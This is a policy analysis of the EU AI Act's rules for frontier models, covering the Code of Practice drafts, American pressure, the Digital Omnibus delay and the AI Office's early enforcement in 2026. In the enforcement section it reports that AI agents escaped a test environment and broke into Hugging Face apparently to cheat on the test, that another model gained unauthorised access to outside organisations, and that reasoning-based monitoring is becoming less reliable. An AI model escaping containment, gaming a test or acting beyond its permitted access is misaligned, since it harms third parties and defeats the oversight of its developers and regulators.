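Other estimates do not isolate the cost of the rules for the most capable models. Totals for all EU digital rules include the DMA, the DSA and data protection, which cost companies money in different ways, for example by changing how they can use personal data in advertising. The best-known estimates for the AI Act date from around 2021, before the systemic-risk tier existed, and cover high-risk systems. Nagrath's article also combines the model rules with the delayed high-risk rules, using Palantir's police software and American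 health technology as examples.

Suppose a company hired 100 extra specialists for the systemic-risk obligations at $500,000 each a year, and spent the same amount again on outside evaluators and computing. The total would be $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $13 billion in Microsoft's example. The staffing and spending figures are invented and deliberately high. OpenAI and Anthropic said the Code largely matches what they already do, so much of the spending would have happened anyway.

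The argument about delay is better than the one about compliance costs, because delay may matter more than money. The Code requires evaluation teams to have enough time to do their work, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks. In a close race, a developer that waits an extra month before each release could lose customers or its lead. But the 20 days can run in parallel with other preparations, and a developer that already tests its models carefully would lose less than a month.

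The second condition is partly true. Chinese developers have the same legal duties as American ones, even if they release their models openly. In practice, a developer can escape these duties in two ways.

A company that gets strong results from less than 10^25 operations of computation stays out of the stricter tier unless the Commission designates its model. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that German companies use most, is not on Epoch AI's list of developers above that level. The threshold benefits efficient developers of any nationality, but American export controls on chips have given Chinese ones a particular reason to be efficient.

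The other way to avoid the obligations is to be beyond the EU's reach. The EU would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no offices or revenue in Europe. Ordering the company to withdraw an openly released model would not work well either, because copies would remain on other people's computers. An American company with European data centres and billions in European sales has much more to lose. So the obligations do constrain American developers more than Chinese ones, even though the text is the same for both.

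The third condition, that the money would otherwise go into research, is a guess. The systemic-risk obligations may even help the United States against China in one respect, since they require developers to protect their models from theft. Heather reasonably counters that the AI Office will hold sensitive information about the most advanced American models, and that the draft Code did not set security standards for the office. Article 55, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, but a legal duty alone will not stop a skilled foreign intelligence service. For a government worried about China, the security of the AI Office's computers is arguably a more serious problem than the cost of compliance.

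### Are the obligations too weak?

Some critics say the obligations achieve too little because they depend on what companies declare about themselves. This criticism and the charge of overreach can both be true, because the Code is very detailed about how companies should test and report but leaves them to decide how much risk is too much.

Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and safety margin, and gives its own reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can currently do, but the Code sets no common limit. Two companies could get the same test results for equally capable models and reach opposite decisions while both following the Code.

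Some of the exceptions are also generous. A company can skip outside evaluation, and some other measures, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not raise the risk, and must have no other known difference that would make it materially more dangerous. The reference model can predate the Code, and so may never have gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

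The timing also favours companies. The AI Office gets the full model report only when the model goes on sale, and if it thinks the company is acting in good faith, most of the report can arrive up to 15 business days later. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more, but five samples are not much for judging a test that may have involved thousands of attempts.

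The vagueness starts in the Act itself. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act writes uncertainty about what these models might do into law, rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible category. This flexibility lets the rules cover dangers that nobody foresaw in 2024. But it also means that a company and the AI Office can disagree in good faith about whether something is a systemic risk, and the company makes the first decision.

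The obligations go beyond self-declaration. The AI Office can test a model itself, and the Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies also cannot retaliate against independent evaluators who publish unwelcome findings, as long as the evaluators follow the disclosure rules.

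External evaluation is the most important of these pre-release checks because it brings in people who do not profit from the launch. It is also the requirement with the weakest basis in the text of the Act. If the EU dropped it to answer the charge of overreach, the company releasing a model would often be the only one to have tested it for the most serious risks.

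## Has American pressure changed the EU's rules?

Between late 2024 and mid-2026 the EU softened parts of its AI rules, as American officials and companies had asked, but left most of what matters to frontier developers unchanged. The four duties in Article 55 remain in place, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on the original date. AI developers, most of them American, won some changes to the Code of Practice, but it is much harder to show that the American government won any.

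### What changed between the drafts of the Code

The Code went through three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of July 2025. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so nothing in the first two drafts can be a response to demands from his administration. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) is therefore a useful baseline. The Italian legal site Diritto Bancario reproduces the third draft's commitments, and Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared all four versions in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

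| Subject | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Five, including illegal discrimination | Four, with discrimination on an optional list | The same four, with discrimination among the examples to draw on |
| Performance indicators | Yes | No | No |
| Outside assessment before release | In specified cases | Unless the model is sufficiently safe | By default, with two exceptions |
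| Whistleblowers | Commitment to protect them and provide reporting channels | Commitment not to retaliate | No separate commitment |
| Adequacy assessments of a company's safety framework | Yes | Yes | No separate commitment |
| Total commitments on systemic risk | 19 | 16 | 10 |

The performance indicators were mostly percentages. One would have measured the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%.

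The drop from 19 commitments to 10 overstates how much was lost, because the drafters merged some of them. Torchio and Goodger count whistleblower protection among the removals, for example, but the final Code still lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one sign of a healthy risk culture. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who wrote the safety chapter acknowledged that legal protection for whistleblowers was inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not mention the US government.

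The final Code also dropped provisions that matter more for any common limit on risk. The second draft asked companies to define their risk tiers, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They would also have had to follow any guidance from the AI Office on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final Code lets each company define its own tiers. It is unclear who asked for this change.

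Developers were already winning concessions before Trump took office. In notes to the second draft of the Code, the drafters said providers had objected to a strict requirement for outside assessment. The providers thought the field was too young and feared the requirement would become a system of prior approval. Other respondents wanted it stricter. The drafters limited outside assessment to specified cases, and noted that companies could disagree with the assessors and that the report containing the results was due only at release. This is the best-documented case of companies changing the Code.

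### The protest from the European Parliament

The third draft caused the loudest political complaint. It listed threats to democratic processes and to fundamental rights, including discrimination, only "for potential consideration". The official summary called them risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future" (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The first draft had required companies to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, and the first two drafts had included large-scale discrimination.

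Later in March, seven members of the European Parliament protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, all seven had worked on the AI Act as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiate a law on Parliament's behalf. They wrote that assessing and mitigating these risks had suddenly become "entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention" of the agreement between the EU institutions. They warned that a provider with extreme political positions could use its model to distort European elections, and they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code of practice.

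The letter's first signatory, Brando Benifei, told Meyer, "I think there is pressure coming from the United States," and added that concessions to Trump "would never be enough". Benifei had met the AI Office's experts that week, so his opinion was well informed, but he did not point to a particular document or conversation. PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Steps Up Pressure On EU Digital Laws* (2025) attributes the more industry-friendly drafts partly to American pressure, also without evidence. It adds that by May, Benifei and others were considering taking the Commission to court if the Code contradicted the Act.

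There is also a legal explanation for the change. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group CDT, the drafters seem to have read the Act's definition of systemic risk as covering only risks caused by the capabilities of the most advanced models. That reading would exclude discrimination, because much weaker models can discriminate too. CDT considers it too narrow, because the Act's recitals give harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. But the drafters could have reached that reading without prompting from Washington.

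The final Code partly met the lawmakers' complaint. When companies look for systemic risks, they must now draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the two-tier list. The final text did not make discrimination a compulsory risk again, but on this point it moved towards Parliament's position while the American government was pressing for a looser Code.

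### Who asked for the final changes?

The US Mission's letter against the Code became public on 25 April 2025, more than six weeks after the third draft. It is therefore very unlikely to be why the drafters dropped the performance indicators or moved discrimination to the optional list in that draft.

Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February is a better candidate. The Commission had planned to release the third draft of the code in the week of 17 February but released it on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The delay of about three weeks could mean that the speech prompted a rethink, but the drafters' workload would explain it equally well, since they had received 336 written responses to the second draft.

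Comparing what each side asked for with what it got is the best test of whether American pressure changed the Code between March and July. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that in July the software lobby BSA, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the final Code's added flexibility, closer match with the Act, protection of trade secrets and reference to the EU's copyright directive. The American government had asked for almost exactly these things in April.

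Industry groups had made similar requests before Washington did. In March, the technology lobby CCIA complained to Euronews about trade secrets and "burdensome external risk assessments", and the internet lobby DOT Europe said that parts of the draft went beyond the Act. Twelve associations from Europe's own digital sector called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Since these groups and Washington wanted much the same thing, it is impossible to tell from the final text whose requests led to this apparent success for Washington.

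Microsoft's requests were more specific. They appear in Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which its German subsidiary sent to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April. It got about half of what it wanted on these four points:

- **Outside assessment.** Microsoft wanted this to be optional. The final Code kept it as the default.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Microsoft wanted to remove this from the compulsory risks because it depends heavily on the product built around a model. It is still one of the four.
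- **Adequacy assessments.** Microsoft wanted to drop an assessment due four weeks after a company notifies the Commission of a model, often before training has finished. The drafters dropped it.
- **Near misses.** Microsoft wanted no duty to report cases in which a serious incident almost happened. The final Code asks for such data only in reports on actual incidents, where it seems to be connected.

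The two requests that failed were the more important ones. The requirement for outside assessment also had the weakest basis in the Act, and both American and European lobbies had attacked it. If American pressure had been decisive, this requirement should have been among the first to be dropped.

Not every change favoured developers. The third draft eased the copyright duties. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), companies that obtain training data from others no longer had to carry out full copyright checks, only to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collectors had respected websites' opt-outs. But Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* concludes that the final version "significantly raises the bar" on copyright. Some companies also wanted more openness. Hugging Face, an AI platform, criticised the third draft in its *EU AI Act* comments for discouraging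 developers from sharing their evaluations.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The most direct public evidence of talks with Washington concerns the Digital Omnibus, which changed the AI Act itself. In early November 2025, an unnamed senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible adjustments to the AI Act and other digital laws (Nolan, 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*).

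The official's word could mean that Americans helped to shape the proposal, or only that Europeans told them what was coming. The newspaper had also seen a draft of the proposal. It would have given companies already using high-risk systems a one-year grace period and postponed fines for breaking transparency rules until August 2027. Neither change concerned the systemic-risk obligations.

The Commission's proposal of 19 November linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards and other guidance, with final deadlines in case these were late. Parliament preferred fixed dates. It adopted its position in spring 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Nearly nine in ten of the members who took part voted for a text that included the delay, so the delay clearly appealed to many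 people with no interest in pleasing Trump.

The first attempt at a deal between Parliament and the member states failed. The main dispute, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, was over machinery and medical devices. Parliament's centre-right, backed by Germany, wanted these products regulated under their industries' own safety laws instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several governments objected. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had described the EU's rules as a "corset" on industrial AI, but the Social Democrats in his coalition urged their European colleagues to resist the changes, which they warned would help foreign companies more than European ones.

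The two sides reached agreement in May, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). The Act's consolidated text is dated 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
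| Duties for new general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk obligations | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay helps American companies that sell high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, but it doesn't give OpenAI or Anthropic more time to evaluate a new model or report an incident.

The package also meant closer supervision for the largest American companies. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the agreement strengthened the AI Office's powers, particularly over general-purpose models and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Most of those platforms are American. The Commission had proposed that the office supervise both a model and the product based on it when one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Otherwise, national authorities would supervise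 many of these products, and a company could face a different regulator in each country. Some companies may therefore prefer the new arrangement, but it does not look like much of a concession to the US government, which objects to European supervision of American technology.

The agreement delayed one part of the Act but tightened another by adding a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

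### European reasons for the delay

Late technical standards best explain which rules the EU delayed. The high-risk rules rely on detailed standards, which the Commission asked two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Torchio and Goodger expected this to take up to three years. Without the standards, a hospital supplier or a maker of recruitment software knows that it must manage risks but has no agreed way to show that it has done so. Model developers already had an agreed way in the Code. The EU delayed the high-risk rules and left the model duties alone, as one would expect if late standards were the reason. If the EU had been trying to satisfy Washington, one would expect it to have given frontier developers some relief as well.

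The standards problem was also under discussion months before the Omnibus. In May 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was considering a pause in the AI Act. According to Torchio and Goodger, it later emerged that the Commission had considered a pause only if there were problems with the standards.

European companies wanted a delay too. Those that Joel Kaplan cited when Meta refused to sign the Code had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. The Omnibus delayed the rules by only 16 months for most high-risk uses and a year for regulated products, and it did not delay the duties for models.

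A broader worry about competitiveness was behind this. In September 2024, two months before Trump was elected, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was one reason Europe was falling behind in technology. *A CoP that works for Europe* (2025), a letter about the third draft of the Code, used Draghi's findings to argue for an "innovation-friendly" legal framework. Von der Leyen made simpler regulation a priority of her second term, and the Omnibus is part of that programme.

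Germany's part in the final talks is also hard to attribute to American pressure. Merz was fighting over rules for machinery and medical devices, which matter a lot to German manufacturers but very little to companies that train frontier models.

American pressure may still have contributed. Worry about tariffs may have made the Commission quicker to accept a delay that European companies already wanted. But the European reasons alone would probably have produced something like the Omnibus.

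### Who had access, and what the Commission denies

American pressure is hard to separate from European pressure, partly because American companies lobby through European governments. Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025) lists six papers on the AI Act that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economy ministry between December 2024 and June 2025. If German officials repeated one of Microsoft's arguments in Brussels, it would have looked like a German position. The register does not show whether they did.

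Companies also had privileged access to the drafting of the Code. Torchio and Goodger cite an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry got special meetings with the Commission and its own workshops. The drafters listed the workshops in the published drafts, and it makes sense to ask developers whether a test is feasible, but critics of the industry did not get the same opportunity. Experts in the working groups also complained that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft. That makes the last four months of drafting, when the American government was most active, the hardest to reconstruct.

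The Omnibus drew similar complaints. In spring 2026, 35 organisations and researchers protested that the AI Office had not set up the Advisory Forum, the Act's formal channel for civil society, seven months after applications closed. According to the Future of Life Institute, debate about the package had instead taken place in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry. Amnesty International argued that the package was deregulation for the benefit of business, and pointed to Amazon's €7 million annual lobbying budget.

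This is good evidence that companies had influence, but not much evidence about whether the American government did. Lobbying budgets and meetings show who had the chance to persuade officials, but not whether they succeeded.

Commission officials have consistently denied trading away the rules. After the lawmakers' letter in March 2025, Meyer quoted Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, as saying that the EU "cannot transact on human rights" or democracy to placate the US. In November, when Nolan reported the talks with Washington, the Commission replied that it "will always remain fully behind the AI Act and its objectives" and had not decided on any delay. Twelve days later, it proposed a delay. In the quoted reply, the Commission did not say whether officials had discussed the changes with the Americans. Its denials of a bargain could be true even if it took American reactions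 into account.

### What would count as proof?

No known change to the model rules can be traced to the American government. It asked for a looser Code, and the final version was looser in several of the ways it wanted, but developers had obtained at least one important concession before Trump took office. A secondhand report from one unnamed official also describes talks with Washington about the AI Act before the Omnibus. These talks, and the tariff threats around them, could plausibly have affected the timing or the Commission's willingness to compromise.

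A change that only Washington had asked for would be one kind of proof that American pressure altered the rules. The known changes don't provide it, because requests from companies or European governments, or the drafters' own legal reasoning, can also explain them.

Internal records would be better evidence. In the second draft, the drafters added notes after most of the commitments explaining what they had changed and often who had objected. The final Code has no such notes. An annotated comparison of the March and July texts, read alongside the US Mission's letter, could show whether any edit followed an American request. For the Omnibus, the Commission's notes of its meetings with American officials could serve the same purpose. EU law lets people request such documents, but the Commission can refuse if releasing them would harm international relations.

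The same records could also show that Commission officials had settled on the high-risk delay before discussing it with the Americans. That would undermine most of the case for American influence on the Omnibus.

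## How has the EU enforced the rules against American developers?

So far, the European Commission has enforced the model rules by asking companies questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and in the autumn it pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. By early December it had apparently announced no model evaluations, formal findings against companies or fines.

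### The steps from a question to a fine

The AI Office still prefers informal talks. Before the European Commission gained its new powers, it wrote that talks with developers would continue afterwards and, if anything, intensify. If talks are not enough, the Commission has five formal options.

1. **Information request.** The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* text, it must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers.
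2. **Evaluation.** The AI Office can test a model if the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* text requires it to consult the AI Board first. If the Commission appoints outside experts, the company can object that they lack independence or expertise.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can tell a company to comply with the rules or reduce a risk. The company can offer commitments instead. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
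4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Commission can limit a model's availability in Europe or make the company withdraw it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, gives developers the procedural rights in a 2019 regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the case is too urgent.
5. **Fine.** The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can ask to see the evidence and can challenge a fine in court.

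The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. For example, it can fine a company for withholding information without testing its model.

The third step has a gap that affects the systemic-risk obligations. *Article 93* lets the European Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but it does not mention Article 55, which sets those obligations. To make a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a company for breaching Article 55, but the milder option, an order to fix the problem, depends on whether the AI Office can test the model well.

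The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. During an evaluation, the Commission can require a company to provide the model's source code and weights, open up the computers that run it, and give evaluators every level of access that its own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

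American officials have complained about the exposure of trade secrets since 2022, and an evaluation like this would expose far more than a written report would. Under the regulation, outside experts must keep what they see confidential and follow adequate security procedures, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

A company facing a fine receives the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Normally, only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the full file. This protects rivals who have given evidence, but the company's own engineers, who know the model best, may not be able to check some of the claims about it.

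The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A company might challenge this power in court because the Act's articles on evaluations and fines let the Commission set detailed arrangements and safeguards but do not mention interim measures. Martin Ebers argued against the draft Code that an implementing act may not add to the law it implements, and that argument would apply here too.

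The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, or after a continuing infringement ends, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each information request restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen confirmed in an interview with Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

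*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the same figure for companies that received questions about copyright, so most of the companies were probably not asked about dangerous capabilities. Those asked about copyright had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

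The Commission sent the safety questions to a smaller group, some of the developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not name them or say how many there were. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, so a company that received no request is not necessarily in better or worse standing than one that did.

The Commission asked this group how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The part of the Code on outside evaluators has the weakest legal basis, but the Commission's question does not itself require them to give access.

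Each request was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a false answer to a simple request, but must send a binding request before it can fine the company for not replying. Euractiv describes a similar process for the requests to AI developers, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company does not reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

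The AI Office has also set up complaint channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, as the experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter had asked.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. Separately, that summer, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

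These incidents involved loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks that the Code makes companies assess. Even so, lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the question as whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

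The doubt arises because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. That makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but these agents affected outsiders. Article 2 does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape is an accident.

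The AI Office has a reasonable case that the Act applies anyway. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The requirement to address development risks would mean little if the Act only covered what happens after release. The exemption also matters less if the model was already on sale. Stan identifies one of the models involved as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Europeans could already use Sol, OpenAI would have to argue that the version in the test was a different, unreleased model.

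OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Reporting it did not commit the company to a legal position, so OpenAI may have believed that the Act required the report, or it may simply have been cautious.

The timing is also a problem, because the duties already applied in July but the Commission could not yet enforce them. OpenAI could object to a fine for conduct before anyone had the power to impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that OpenAI had left the underlying weaknesses in place after 2 August.

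### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

Two days before the Commission's new powers began, senior officials responded to the summer's hacking incidents by saying developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In early September, the Commission warned the industry to take incident reporting seriously.

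Later that month, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum.

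The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the worst of its known incidents, but not the other two, so it may be reading the duty narrowly. If so, companies decide for themselves which incidents the regulator hears about, and outsiders may be the first to reveal the rest.

This makes the dispute over RubyGems important even if the agents did no damage. A failed attack can show as much about a model's behaviour as a successful one, but the final Code does not seem to contain a separate duty to report near misses.

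### The questions of October and November

By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office acted because it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

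It is unclear whether the October reports describe a new round of requests. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The August questions covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing the same letters.

Uuk reports that the Commission contacted both companies again in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The answers about effects in the EU could help settle whether the Act applies, because a systemic risk must by definition have a significant impact on the EU market.

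The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out while it works. If that reasoning becomes harder to follow, or no longer reflects what the model is doing, a company can miss an attack even with a monitoring system in place. The question therefore concerns whether the companies' safeguards will keep working, as well as what happened in the summer.

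The AI Office may test a model once it considers a company's information insufficient. It has reportedly already found the voluntary documents insufficient. If it decides the same about the formal answers, it can demand access to the models, which could lead to the first evaluation.

### What access could the EU demand to Claude Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic wanted them to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was less certain.

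It is harder to tell how the EU's rules apply when a developer restricts a model's release. In April, the AI Office could ask Anthropic for access to Mythos but could not require Anthropic to grant it. Since August the office has had the power to evaluate models, but Anthropic's duties still depend on whether a model is on the European market. The Commission treats access through a programming interface or a cloud service as placing a model on the market, so supplying even one European customer could be enough. A developer that supplied only American organisations could argue that most of the Act did not apply, although it might still have to notify the Commission that it had trained the model.

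The Act also limits the AI Office's access to two purposes, assessing a model's risks and checking compliance. Article 92 would not give a European bank or cybersecurity agency the right to use Mythos to find weaknesses in its own systems, so the developer still decides which organisations get that kind of access. It could matter as much to Europe's security as an evaluation, because organisations with the model can fix their software before attackers obtain something similar.

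### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan. Christoph considers the office significantly underresourced and cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus added to the office's workload by making it responsible for many products built on these models.

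The office's 36 staff can send letters to 30 companies, but checking the answers is much harder. To verify a developer's claim that its model will not help someone attack a power grid, the office needs people who could design the test themselves and enough computing power to run it many times. A developer can assign far more staff to one model than the office has for all the models it oversees.

The Commission can hire outside experts, but Christoph points out that few people are qualified to assess a frontier model. The procedural regulation narrows the choice further by requiring the Commission, when it judges an expert's independence, to consider any contracts the expert has had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators work for AI companies, since those companies are the main customers for such tests. The Commission can still hire experts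 with such contracts, but doing so invites objections from the company under investigation.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). This would let officials see more closely how companies make decisions, but they would need staff for it. Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not sufficient, and suggests a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as when to stop testing. Developers would have to disclose these choices but could still make them as they liked. Disclosure would help a small regulator compare companies, but not check whether their test results were correct.

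### The open letter to EU leaders

In November 2026, three groups that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, along with researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that systemic risk had changed fundamentally during the year because Mythos and other new models had dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems had attacked European computer systems.

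According to Uuk, the letter asks the Commission to follow its information requests with its other powers where needed, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. It also calls for the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results, because the strictest obligations depend on companies' own declarations.

The second request is more useful than the first in the short term. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate a model, but threatening to use it will not impress a developer that doubts the office can do the work. More staff and equipment would also protect companies, since a regulator that can test models reliably is less likely to punish a developer over a faulty test. The verification problem is real, though Pour Demain has a stake in this argument because it has already campaigned for a larger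 office.

### Has fear of American retaliation slowed enforcement?

There are reasons to suspect that the Commission is holding back to avoid American retaliation. It gained its powers nine days after Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices, and it knows that a large fine on an American developer could lead to tariffs. It has not publicly named most of the companies it questioned, and four months after gaining its powers it does not seem to have gone beyond requests for information, despite the summer's incidents.

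The timing of the requests suggests that the Commission was not too frightened to act against American companies. It used its powers for the first time only a month after Trump's announcement, and in the autumn it increased the pressure on two of America's most prominent AI companies. It had also fined Google in July, while trade talks were under way.

Any of four other factors could make the office move slowly, even if the US government had no objection. The Act requires the office to find a company's information insufficient before testing its model for compliance. The legal position on the Hugging Face incident is uncertain, and the evaluation unit is small. Losing its first case in court would also damage the office's authority in every later one.

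The Commission says it is prepared to go further. In Dublin, Virkkunen said that it stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Such statements are easy to make, but the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

The DSA's main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, when Biden was president and tariffs over European technology rules were not a serious prospect. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine within the first year. A first year without fines under the AI Act would therefore be normal. If the Commission also began no evaluation or formal case in that year, it would be moving more slowly than it did under the DSA. That would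 be harder to explain by the usual pace of European regulation, though a shortage of staff could still account for it.

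## What would a jointly fixed risk level have to settle, and how far apart are the two sides?

A jointly fixed risk level would be a limit on the danger from frontier AI that the United States and the EU both adopted and applied. Neither has fixed such a limit even for itself. To set one together, they would have to answer six questions:

- Which harms count, and how bad must they be?
- Is the limit a probability, a level of capability or a required safeguard?
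- Does it apply to each model or to all models together?
- Who estimates the risk?
- Who checks the estimate?
- What happens when a model exceeds the limit?

### The EU lets each company write its own limit

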